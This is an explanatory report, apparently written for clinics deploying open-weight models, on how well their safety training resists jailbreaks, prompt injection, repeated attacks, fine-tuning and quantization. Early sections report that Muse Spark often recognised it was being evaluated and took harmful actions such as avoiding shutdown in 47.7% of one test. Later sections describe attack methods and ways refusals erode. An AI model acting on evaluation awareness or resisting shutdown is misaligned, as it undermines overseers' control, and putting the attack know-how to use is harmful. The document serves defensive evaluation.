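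Some of Muse Spark's best safety figures would not carry over to a model distilled from it. Meta reported that Muse Spark refused 98.0% of prompts on a test of dangerous biology and 99.4% on one about chemical agents, but Meta ran these tests on the deployed system, with its other safeguards in place. An outside red team also found a handful of working jailbreaks, most of which Meta fixed in Meta AI before launch. If a fix was made in a filter, it would not protect people who download a distilled model.

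All such tests also call for caution because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being evaluated. Apollo Research, an independent tester of AI models, found that Muse Spark recognised this more often than any model it had previously examined. Meta followed up and found signs that the awareness affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. That is reassuring about the decision to launch Muse Spark, but less so about how a model distilled from it would behave with a real patient in ordinary use. The Glimmer card reports no equivalent check.

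### Risk ratings borrowed from the larger model

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets out how the company handles AI capabilities that could lead to catastrophe in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, and loss of human control over AI. Glimmer falls outside the framework's definition of frontier AI because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta rated it as a precaution and gave it "moderate or lower risk" in all three areas. It based the chemical and biological rating on tests of Glimmer. It inferred the other two ratings because Muse Spark, the more capable model, had received the same ones.

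Glimmer scored 2 to 13 percentage points lower than Muse Spark on all six chemistry and biology tests that appear in both documents, which supports the premise that it is the weaker model. Its scores were close to those of Gemma 4 and Qwen, which were already available, so releasing it probably gave would-be attackers little that was new. These comparisons matter because Meta had rated Muse Spark "high risk" in this area before safeguards.

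For cyberattacks, the inference is reasonable because Meta based Muse Spark's rating chiefly on its limited ability to carry out attacks, and a weaker model is even less able. But Meta also counted the model's refusals and the company's monitoring in its favour. A downloaded model lacks that monitoring, and its refusals needed separate testing.

The risk of loss of control is harder to infer because it depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. In a test of whether models take harmful actions on their own initiative, for instance to avoid being shut down, Muse Spark did so at a rate of 47.7%, compared with zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A less capable model is less likely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its tendencies, so the rating may well be right, but it doesn't show how often Glimmer would take such actions.

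The three ratings are of little use to the clinic because they concern mass harm. A model could deserve the lowest rating in every area and still reveal one patient's letter to another.

### Muse Spark Open

On October 15, 2026, Meta released the weights of a version of Muse Spark. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and Meta advertises that it runs on two linked desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that open weights carry their own considerations and that Meta gave the model "additional safety post-training for that reason". PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by a team at Meta, adds that this training was meant to make the model more robust against misuse when it runs without guardrails around it.

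Neither announcement describes the training. It might have been more examples of refusals, reinforcement learning with a stricter judge, or repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and these would protect a deployer to very different degrees. Given the stated purpose, Meta evidently thought that a model suited to its own servers, behind its own filters, needed more training before it could run without them.

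To bring the original Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk down from "high", Meta relied on refusals, on detecting and deterring persistent abusers, and on monitoring suspicious users over long periods. Meta loses detection and monitoring once someone downloads the weights, so training has to make up for them unless the open version is less capable in these subjects. Meta states that the open version met its framework's thresholds for release and that results "demonstrate strong safeguards across risk categories measured". In the announcement, Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". That report would follow the release, whereas the report on the original Muse Spark is dated before anyone could download the model's weights.

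Deployers also face risks other than misuse, such as prompt injection. Neither announcement mentions it, so a clinic shouldn't assume that the additional training covered attacks hidden in its letters.

Meta combines training with other safeguards in its own products. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026 and hosts itself. Meta trained the agent's model to be aware of prompt injection, but designed the rest of the system assuming that an attack may succeed. The agent runs in an isolated part of a virtual computer, never receives real passwords, and communicates with the outside world only through a component it cannot override. Other models inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. Meta also pays outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects a single user, which suggests that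 it expects some to exist.

### Gemma 4

Google DeepMind describes safety measures at three points in the training of Gemma 4. It filtered the pre-training data to reduce the risk of unsafe output and removed certain personal information. It removed examples with unsafe or toxic answers from the post-training data. It also used what it calls "train-time mitigations" to bring the models into line with Google's safety policies.

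The report does not explain this phrase. The policies behind it cover child sexual abuse, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. A careless answer about sleeping tablets could fall under dangerous content, but an instruction to cancel appointments, hidden in a letter, fits none of these categories.

The post-training section of the report says that Google included data that encourages the model to refer to its source text, hedge and refuse, in order to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. A model that declines to name the dose in a leaflet it has not seen is being accurate. This is useful in a clinic, but a reader could easily mistake such refusals for resistance to attack.

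The post-training section of the Gemma 4 report says that Google followed an approach similar to the one it used for Gemma 3, the previous generation. According to the 2025 Gemma 3 report, that approach combined distillation from a large instruction-tuned model with reinforcement learning, where the rewards included one for being less harmful. Gemma 4 therefore probably went through some ordinary safety training. The Gemma 4 report does not mention adversarial training, so it is unclear whether Google also searched for attacks and trained the model on them.

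Google reports major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety, few unjustified refusals, and "minimal policy violations" at all model sizes, but it gives no figures for these results. The omission is a choice, since the report gives scores to a tenth of a point for mathematics, coding and vision. "Minimal" might mean one violation in a hundred prompts or one in ten thousand, and the difference would matter to a clinic with a thousand conversations a month. Google also doesn't disclose whether the prompts were attacks or plain requests.

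Google DeepMind recommends that deployers adopt safeguards suited to their own product policies, monitor continuously and use techniques that protect privacy, and it points them to a toolkit it publishes for this purpose. It also commits to "monitoring downstream model usage", but it cannot monitor conversations on a clinic's own server.

### Whether Gemma inherits Gemini's training

Google has published a much fuller account of adversarial training for Gemini, its closed model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can read a user's email and call functions such as sending a message. The attacker controls one of the emails and tries to make the agent send him private information. He uses automated methods to plant an instruction in the email, observe how the model responds, and revise the wording until it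 works or the attempts run out.

The team then fine-tuned Gemini on successful attacks of this kind, training it to carry out the user's request and ignore the planted instruction. This made Gemini 2.5 harder to divert without a significant loss of general ability. The team also tested several defences outside the model, some of which looked strong until the attacker adapted to them. They concluded that training makes attacks harder but does not make the model immune, and recommended combining it with other protections.

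This is adversarial training in the strict sense. Gemma's similarities to Gemini do not show that it has had the same training, though a deployer could easily assume so. Google describes the two families as close relatives. They share a tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and Google DeepMind writes that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models". But models trained differently can undergo the same evaluations, and Google has not published Gemma's results.

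Gemma 4 could have learned to ignore planted instructions through distillation, if the model that taught it was a Gemini with this training and the teaching material included such instructions. The Gemma 4 report confirms neither condition. In Meta's prompt-injection test, attacks succeeded slightly less often against Gemma than against Glimmer. Distillation could explain this, but so could many other things. Deployers currently have no evidence that the Gemini work protects their copy of Gemma.

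### OpenAI, SecAlign and DeepSeek

In its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI says it filtered the pre-training data for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In post-training, it used deliberative alignment and taught the models to give system instructions priority over those of developers and users. Compared with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model, the open models scored about as well against known jailbreaks but worse at following system instructions when a user's message conflicted with them. That weakness matters to a clinic that plans to write "never reveal another patient's appointments" into those instructions. OpenAI also warns deployers to filter the models' raw reasoning before showing it to users, because it did not train the reasoning itself to be safe.

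*Meta SecAlign* (2025), a research project by Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues from Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, gives the fullest recipe for resisting prompt injection. It adapts existing Llama models by adding a separate slot to the conversation template for untrusted material, such as a web page or an uploaded letter. Each training example has an instruction planted in that slot, and preference optimisation trains the model to answer the user's request rather than obey the planted text. The team released the weights and the method, so other researchers can repeat the work and attack the resulting models. The protection depends on the deployer putting untrusted text in the right slot. If the clinic's software pastes the letter into the patient's own message, nothing marks it as untrusted. Meta's card for Muse Glimmer does not mention SecAlign, and coming from the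 same company is not evidence that Glimmer had this training.

Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek has described safety in one older model, DeepSeek-R1, fairly concretely. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Guo, Yang and colleagues report that they collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used them to train the reward model that judged safety during reinforcement learning. They rated the model alone as moderately safe, about as safe as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and found that its safety improved considerably when it was combined with the risk-control system DeepSeek runs around its own service. Jailbreaks made the model much more likely to give unsafe answers. They advised anyone who deploys the open weights to add similar controls. These results may not apply to the newer models DeepSeek has since released.

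### The disclosures side by side

The table includes Gemini for comparison, although its weights are closed. "Published numbers" refers to safety results in the documents discussed above.

| Model | Training method named | Detail disclosed | Published numbers | Advice to deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Safety fine-tuning, safety reinforcement learning, privacy training, distillation | Subjects of the training, but no examples, amounts or sources of attacks | Prompt injection and privacy; chemical and biological knowledge | Test for your own use and languages, add guardrails, have a person confirm irreversible actions |
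| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | "Additional safety post-training" | Purpose only, in the announcements | None in the announcement, which refers to the model card | None on safeguards in the announcement |
| Gemma 4 (Google DeepMind) | Data filtering, "train-time mitigations" | Content policies and what the filters removed | None; results in words | Add safeguards suited to the product, monitor, protect privacy |
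| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Adversarial fine-tuning against prompt injection | Attack methods, scenario and correct response | Attack success rates | Combine training with other defences |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Data filtering, deliberative alignment, instruction priority | Methods and order of priority | Refusals, jailbreaks and instruction conflicts, compared with o4-mini | Add safeguards where needed, filter the reasoning before showing it |
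| SecAlign (Meta and Berkeley) | Preference optimisation against prompt injection | Full method, with weights | Attack success rates and general ability | Put untrusted text in its own slot |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Reinforcement learning with a safety reward model | Size and labelling of the safety data | Safety scores with and without risk controls, and under jailbreaks | Add comparable risk controls |

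## How well released models resist attack

Deployers mostly cannot tell from developers' documents whether safety training covers the attacks they will face. Because the weights are public, outside researchers can test this by attacking a model as its developer released it, without added filters or further training. In their tests, most open-weight models refuse most harmful requests made in a single message, but many comply when an attacker keeps trying. The rates vary so much with the attack, the number of tries, the judge and the language that none can be used to predict the rate for a particular product.

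### Single messages and conversations

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, attacked eight open-weight models in two ways (Chang, Conley and colleagues, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, 2025). It sent each model 1,024 separate prompts from a private collection, with no follow-up. It also used another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to hold conversations with each model, averaging five to ten turns. These conversations covered 96 harmful goals and used five tactics, such as escalating gradually from harmless questions or splitting a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each conversation had reached its goal.

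| Model | Success with a single message | Success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu) | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 15.3% | 25.9% |

On average, attacks succeeded 13% of the time with a single message and 64% of the time in a conversation. Part of that gap comes from persistence, since an attacker who made seven independent tries at 13%, one for each turn of a seven-turn conversation, would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a conversation is not, on average, a much stronger attack than the same number of separate messages. Persistence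 is less able to explain the differences between models. By the same calculation, Qwen3 should have failed in 61% of conversations and Gemma in 69%, but they failed in 86% and 26%.

Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco attribute these differences to the developers' priorities. They say Meta, Mistral and Alibaba focus on capability and leave safeguards to the deployer, while Google and OpenAI put more work into safety. Some of the developers' statements fit this. Mistral acknowledges that its model has no moderation mechanisms, and Meta says it puts deployers "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". But the Cisco team inferred the priorities from technical reports and did not test whether they caused the results.

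Gemma is the least convincing example. Cisco tested the 1-billion-parameter version, which is less than a tenth the size of any other model in the table. A model that small may lose track of a long conversation or give an answer too poor to be harmful, and either would look like resistance. Gemma also complied with single-message attacks more often than Qwen3 did, which counts against the idea that Google's training was more careful.

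Cisco has a commercial interest in the result, because it describes the testing tool as part of AI Defense, a product it sells, and the paper recommends buying that kind of protection. Nobody outside the company can repeat the test, because the prompts are private. The size of the second experiment is unclear. The paper reports 499 conversations "across all models". That would be about 62 per model, too few to distinguish models with similar rates. But 96 goals and five tactics make 480 combinations, so 499 may instead be the number per model.

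GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so a current one would probably attack more effectively. As a judge, it could have counted too many or too few attacks as successful. The broad finding still looks right, because Meta, which has the opposite interest, got a similar result. Its automated attacker, GOAT, succeeded on nearly all of its goals against Llama 3.1.

### Four generations of Gemma

Deployers today are more likely to consider Gemma 4 than the small Gemma 3 model that Cisco tested. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran the same automated attack on one model from each of the four Gemma generations. The attack software combines and alters jailbreak prompts over 200 rounds of 50 prompts, and keeps the best one it finds for each combination of tactic, disguise and type of harm. Mitra ran the attack three times per model, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge.

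The attack success rate measures what share of the prompts kept at the end of the search drew a harmful answer. For Gemma 4 it was 12.3%, or about one in eight of the best attacks found among some 10,000 candidates. Cisco's rates measure something different, so the two can't be compared directly. Mitra also sent each model 400 plain harmful requests without any search.

| Model | All categories | Cybercrime | Misinformation | Plain requests |
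|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 7B | 21.3% | 70.4% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.0% | 47.2% | 16.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.7% | 83.3% | 79.6% | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.3% | 1.9% | 52.8% | 4.6% |

Resistance fell from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 and recovered in Gemma 4. Every search against Gemma 3 was more successful than every search against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, and plain requests showed the same pattern. With only three searches per model, Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The models also grew with each generation, so size may account for some of the change.

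The reason Gemma 3 did worse is unknown, because Google has not published the training details that would explain it. Gemma 3 was the first Gemma that could process images, and Mitra suspects that this change disrupted the safety training. But Gemma 4 also processes images, and it resisted attack best of all.

Summaries of this study may give much higher figures from the first version of the paper, which counted every answer that was not a refusal as a successful attack. That gave 68.7% for Gemma 3 and 33.9% for Gemma 4. The November 2026 revision counts an answer only if it is also harmful. The lower figures still depend on the judge. When a larger Llama model checked 46 answers that the first judge had rated harmful, it rated 34 of them harmful, including only six of the nine about misinformation. The three searches also gave widely different results for misinformation in Gemma 4, so the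 52.8% is a rough estimate.

Google reports that Gemma 4 is a major improvement over earlier Gemma models in every category of content safety. Mitra's results mostly support this for Gemma 3, since attack success rates fell in six of seven categories from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. The exception was copyright, where one of the three searches produced nearly all the successful attacks. But Gemma 4 was about three times as likely as Gemma 2 to produce misinformation under attack.

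The two accounts don't strictly conflict, because Google's content policies for Gemma don't cover misinformation. A deployer who takes "every category" to mean every kind of harm would overestimate what Google has claimed. The omission matters for a clinic, because someone could get its chatbot to write a persuasive false claim about a vaccine and publish it under the clinic's name.

When Mitra replayed attacks that had worked on one Gemma generation against another, between 1.4% and 7.9% succeeded. Upgrading the model therefore makes most of an attacker's existing prompts useless, but the attacker can search again for prompts that work on the new model.

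### Instructions hidden in documents

For prompt injection, the most direct comparison of current models comes from Meta. Its card for Muse Glimmer gives a utility score alongside each attack success rate:

| Model | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.6% | 90.8% |
| Muse Glimmer | 28.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.3% | 92.7% |

In tests of this kind, utility usually means the share of the user's tasks that the model completes. Meta calls the test "Siren AgentDojo", which suggests that it adapted the public benchmark *AgentDojo*. In that benchmark, a model manages an email account, uses a banking website or books travel while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. It has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Meta does not explain in its card what the Siren version changes, which attacks it uses, how many tries each attack gets or what counts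 as success.

If Meta used about as many cases as the original, chance could easily explain the difference of 2.8 percentage points between Glimmer and Gemma, but it could not explain Qwen's higher rate. All three figures are high for models meant to act on a user's behalf. Glimmer followed planted instructions in more than a quarter of cases, despite safety training on this threat.

An average also hides which instructions the model followed. The US standards agency NIST has run experiments on this kind of attack and recommends examining the results for each task as well as the total. A rate of 28% might mean that a model nearly always obeys an instruction to cancel an appointment and never obeys one to forward a patient's records, or the reverse. The clinic would need different precautions in each case. NIST also advises testers to keep adapting their attacks, because a system that resists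 every known attack may still have other weaknesses.

### What each stage of training adds

Comparing finished models from different companies can't show which part of the training made them resistant, because the models differ in many other ways. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing Tülu 3, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They tried to get each copy to comply with 200 harmful requests, allowing up to ten steps per request, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the judge.

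The tests used three classes of attack. Template attacks insert the request into a prewritten prompt that disguises it. In rewriting attacks, another language model revises the prompt after each refusal. Gradient attacks use the target model's weights to compute a string of characters that makes the target model more likely to comply. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded within ten steps.

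| Stage completed | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only (base model) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| Preference optimisation | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 79% | 54% |

The base model complied with everything, which is a good reason to check that a download is the instruction-tuned version. Supervised fine-tuning provided all the protection, and the two later stages removed much of it. After the last stage, template attacks succeeded nearly as often as against the base model.

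A likely reason is that the later stages were designed for other purposes. The Tülu 3 recipe introduces safety examples during supervised fine-tuning, according to Chang, Kuo and colleagues, who used most of the same recipe for their identically trained models. The final stage rewards answers that software can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks and that all-or-nothing rewards did less to encourage careful refusals, but they didn't test either explanation.

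Meta's reinforcement learning for Glimmer did include penalties for unsafe answers, so this decline may not apply to it. The same team compared a Qwen model before and after safety reinforcement learning and found that it helped unevenly. The training made gradient attacks more successful and barely reduced the success rate of template attacks, from 86% of requests to 83%. Protection also varied by subject, and getting the trained model to help with cybercrime took about a fifth of the computation needed to make it produce harassment. A developer that reports "safety reinforcement learning" could therefore have a model that resists harassment requests well but cybercrime requests poorly.

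Larger models were harder to break, but mainly with gradient attacks, which take more computation. Across three Qwen2.5 models, the success rate of gradient attacks fell from 99% on the smallest (half a billion parameters) to 73% on the largest (7 billion). The success rate of template attacks fell only from 99% to 94%, so choosing a larger model would do little to stop someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum.

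Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that success rates should be reported with the computation an attack needs, since most attackers would be put off if it needed enough. On the finished Tülu model, gradient attacks needed about 20 times as much computation as templates to succeed on half the requests. This measure is useful for comparing attacks, but all of them were quick. On a single graphics card, templates and rewriting took 30 to 60 minutes for all 200 requests, or 9 to 18 seconds each, and gradient attacks took one to three minutes per request. These times might discourage someone planning thousands of attacks, but probably not someone who wants a screenshot of one embarrassing response.

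### Why one score does not carry over

A model's good score against one set of attacks often doesn't hold for different attacks, related models or other languages.

Kapoor and colleagues tested jailbreaks on the four models whose most likely answers to harmful requests without a jailbreak had all been refusals. They put 30 harmful requests into 18 jailbreak templates and sampled 100 answers to each resulting prompt. Three of the models gave at least one harmful answer to every request, and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, did so for 77% of requests.

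Templates also changed the models' ranking, though Llama did best both with and without them. On plain requests, Mistral 7B was by far the most likely to give a harmful answer. With the most effective template for each request, the average probability of a harmful answer was about 0.91 for the two Qwen models and 0.78 for Mistral. A deployer that chose Qwen over Mistral based on the plain requests would get the model more vulnerable to templates.

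Scores for a related model are also a poor substitute. Chang, Kuo and colleagues tried more than 3,000 jailbreak prompts on their 150 small models, with 20 answers to each. Models that shared a pre-training run were vulnerable to almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.81 for models pre-trained in separate runs on the same data, barely higher than the 0.78 for models trained on different data.

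Different sizes of a model generally come from separate pre-training runs, so a list of prompts that the 1-billion-parameter Gemma withstood is weak evidence of which ones the 12-billion-parameter Gemma will withstand. The experiment used models of at most 1 billion parameters, and larger models might be more alike in which prompts they withstand.

Overall rates were also unreliable for comparing training data. When the team compared two datasets by training one model on each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of six models per dataset. The judge added a larger error, which exceeds most of the differences between models that companies advertise. It scored the models as failing to refuse 53% of jailbreak prompts on average, but after checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimated the true figure at 28%.

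The language of a request changes results in a less obvious way. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models with 543 undisguised harmful requests in English and in African languages, taking one answer to each. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into refusals, harmful answers and off-target answers, in which the model seemed not to have understood the request. The figures below for African languages are averages over Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba.

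| Model | Harmful answers: English | Harmful answers: African languages | Off-target: English | Off-target: African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.1% | 15.6% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.4% | 16.6% | 2.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.1% | 21.9% | 3.8% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 5.4% | 7.9% | 3.9% | 14.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.7% | 10.7% | 1.9% | 20.9% |

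Every model in the table except Gemma 3 refused less often in the African languages. Harmful answers became more common, but for most models the larger increase was in off-target answers, which were harmless only because the model had not understood the request. Mixing English into the African-language prompts made off-target answers less common but did not consistently increase harmful ones.

DeepSeek-3.2 also misunderstood harmless prompts, giving off-target answers to 11% of them in English and 47% in Amharic. If a patient asks in Amharic how many tablets she can take, an answer about something else may be more dangerous than a refusal.

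The setting of a request also mattered, even in English. Llama 4 Maverick gave harmful answers to 7% of a standard set of requests, and to 21% after native speakers rewrote them around African places and institutions. DeepSeek's rate rose from zero to 12%. The rewritten requests were often more detailed, which may explain part of the increase. Still, a deployer outside the United States has reason to doubt a score based on American examples, even if all its users write in English.

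Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers per language to check a sample of answers from five models. GPT-4.1's judgments matched the speakers' majority judgment 65% of the time overall, 80% in Swahili and 57% in Amharic. The changes of one or two percentage points in the table are therefore too small to mean much, but the increase in off-target answers is large and appears in nearly every model.

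### Repeated tries

Attackers rarely stop after one attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, which is lower than almost any overall rate in the tables above, and that attempts are independent. The chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance passes 50% at the 35th attempt and reaches about 98% by the 200th.

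Attempts on a real model are not independent, and this can make the true figure much lower or much higher.

An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts is lower when the attempts repeat the same failure. Some testers, including Mitra, set a model to give only its most likely answer. A prompt that fails once will then normally fail every time, so sending it 50 times is no better than sending it once. Meta recommends running Muse Glimmer at a temperature of 1.0, a setting at which the model picks each word fragment at random according to its probability. If a clinic follows this advice, an attacker who sends the same prompt again may get a different answer.

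Some requests are also harder than others. Suppose half of all requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, which gives the same 2% average. An attacker who makes 50 attempts at one randomly chosen request then has a 44% chance of success instead of 64%. In the extreme case, 2% of requests always work and the rest never do, and his chance after 50 attempts is still only 2%. This variation always lowers the chance of success for an attacker who wants one particular thing, such as another patient's diagnosis. But if he would accept any harmful answer, he can try 50 different requests, and his chance goes back to 64%.

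Ehghaghi and colleagues found a ceiling of this sort when they computed attacks on a very small Qwen model and used them against a larger one. The success rate rose over the first few steps, then levelled off at about 15% despite further computation.

The true figure is higher when the attacker learns from each refusal. If his first attempt has a 2% chance of success and each failure teaches him enough to add one percentage point, he has a 49% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 18% if he learns nothing. Early results can therefore understate how often such an attacker succeeds. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, used 21 scenarios in which the attacking model could see how its target had responded and change its approach. The opening message succeeded no more than 1% of the time, so a test that counted only opening messages would have made every target look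 nearly perfect.

Limiting each visitor to five messages an hour would not stop an attacker who practises on his own copy of the model, because he could make his 50 attempts at home and send the clinic only the prompt that worked. That prompt might still fail, because the clinic's chatbot has its own written instructions and generates a new answer each time. But its chance of working would be much higher than 2%, and the clinic's records would not show the earlier failures.

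## What happens to safety training when the model is changed

Published attack success rates mostly describe models as their developers released them, but few deployers run a model in exactly that form. The clinic's contractor may train Muse Glimmer further on old letters, and a clinic with a single graphics card needs a compressed copy. Either change can weaken the model's refusals, even if the clinic doesn't intend it to.

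### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on ordinary instructions and answers can make it less safe (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Other teams have since found the same, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026) cite several that found 100 harmless examples can severely damage a model's safety. Screening the data for harmful text doesn't help, because the data contains none.

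One explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a response. Each token a model writes depends on those before it, so a reply that begins "I'm sorry, but" nearly always goes on to refuse, while one that begins "Of course" usually goes on to help. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse by changing little more than its opening words, and further training can change them back. The clinic's letters contain thousands of replies that open helpfully, such as "Thank you for your message, we have moved your appointment", and almost none that decline. Training on these letters makes a helpful opening more likely, even in reply to requests the model should refuse.

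Suppose the model opens its response to harmful requests with a refusal 98% of the time. The log-odds of refusing are then ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 2, the model still refuses 87% of the time. If it lowers them by 4, the model refuses 47% of the time, and by 6, only 11%. Early fine-tuning may therefore reduce refusals only slightly, even though the same amount of further training would reduce them much more.

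In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this competition between openings inside a model. They measured how strongly each layer favoured words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. In the safety-trained model, the refusal signal was stronger in the last layers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal signal remained, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. When the researchers copied activations from one version of the model into the other, the final layer had the most influence on which signal was stronger. Starting the reply with refusal-like words reduced the attack success rate by 50% without any change to the weights. The fine-tuned model apparently still detected harmful requests, but this no longer led it to refuse.

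The same team measured how sensitive the model's behaviour was to small changes in its weights. For refusals, 49% of this sensitivity lay in a single direction within each part of the network, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. A behaviour that depends on so few directions is easier to disturb by accident. After the 100 examples, sensitivity in one component of the last layer had risen 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science answers.

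### How much safety fine-tuning removes

In the worst case Guo and colleagues tested, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. A contractor who checked only whether the fine-tuned model could still perform its task would notice a modest decline and miss the loss of refusals. The researchers safety-trained their main test model themselves, so Meta's longer safety training may hold up better.

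Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and had another model score the safety of its answers throughout the run. The score started at about 5.0. At first the weights moved quickly in the direction that training on harmful data would have taken them, but the score dropped only to about 4.0. Then the weights moved more slowly, and the score fell sharply to below 1.0. The log-odds example above suggests one way this can happen. A contractor who tests the model early in the run and finds its refusals intact can't assume that they will survive the rest of the training.

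Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training in audio models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, a 2026 study of three such models, found that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had picked recordings that resembled harmful content, so a clinic that fine-tuned a telephone assistant on ordinary calls would probably weaken its safety training less.

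Researchers disagree about how much the choice of examples matters. Wang and colleagues score each example's risk by computing the change it would make to the weights and checking whether that change points more towards a harmful version of the model or a safer one. In their experiments, these scores were a good guide to how much safety the model lost. Guo and colleagues found that examples did similar damage whether they conflicted strongly with safety training, conflicted little, or were selected at random. The two teams ranked examples by different methods, so both results may be right. A risk score might help a contractor choose between two sets of letters, but Guo and colleagues' results are a good reason to test the model afterwards, however clean the data looks.

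These experiments measured responses to harmful requests, but the clinic also worries about instructions hidden in letters. According to Meta's October 2026 technical report on Muse Glimmer, reinforcement learning penalised the model whenever it carried out an attacker's planted instruction, and rewarded it for finishing the user's task and for recognising in its reasoning that the material was untrusted. The clinic's old correspondence would give the model no practice at resisting planted instructions. This resistance might fade as quickly as refusals do or last much longer, so the clinic would have to measure it separately.

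### Compression to fewer bits

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 values. If a group of weights lies between −0.75 and 0.75, those values are 0.1 apart, and rounding changes a weight by up to 0.05. With eight bits, the values would be 17 times closer together. Each rounding error is small, but quantizing a model introduces billions of them.

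Muse Glimmer's language model takes up 55.7 gigabytes at full precision, too much for most single graphics cards. Meta compressed it in several ways, compared how well each version predicted unseen text and code, then tested the candidates on 15 reasoning and agentic tasks. Average accuracy was 75.7% at full precision, 75.6% for the larger of the two compressed versions Meta released, and 74.8% for the smaller. These figures and the 0.2% and 1.0% degradation on the model card measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether compression weakened the safety training.

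*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether stable quality can replace a safety test. The study covers 51 combinations of model and compressed format, using six models of up to 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, whose quality score rose by 8 points as its refusal rate fell by 68.

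The table gives the largest change in refusals in either direction, as counted by a judge model. This count differs somewhat from the direct measure used for the figures above. The last column counts the combinations in which quality held but refusals fell sharply.

| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusals | Quality held, refusals fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 4 | 2.6 points | 0 |
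| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 6 | 1.8 points | 0 |
| 5-bit (Q5_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| 3-bit (Q3_K_S) | 6 | 8.2 points | 1 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 6 | 16.4 points | 2 |
| 4-bit (AWQ) | 5 | 56.8 points | 3 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 6 | 51.4 points | 4 |

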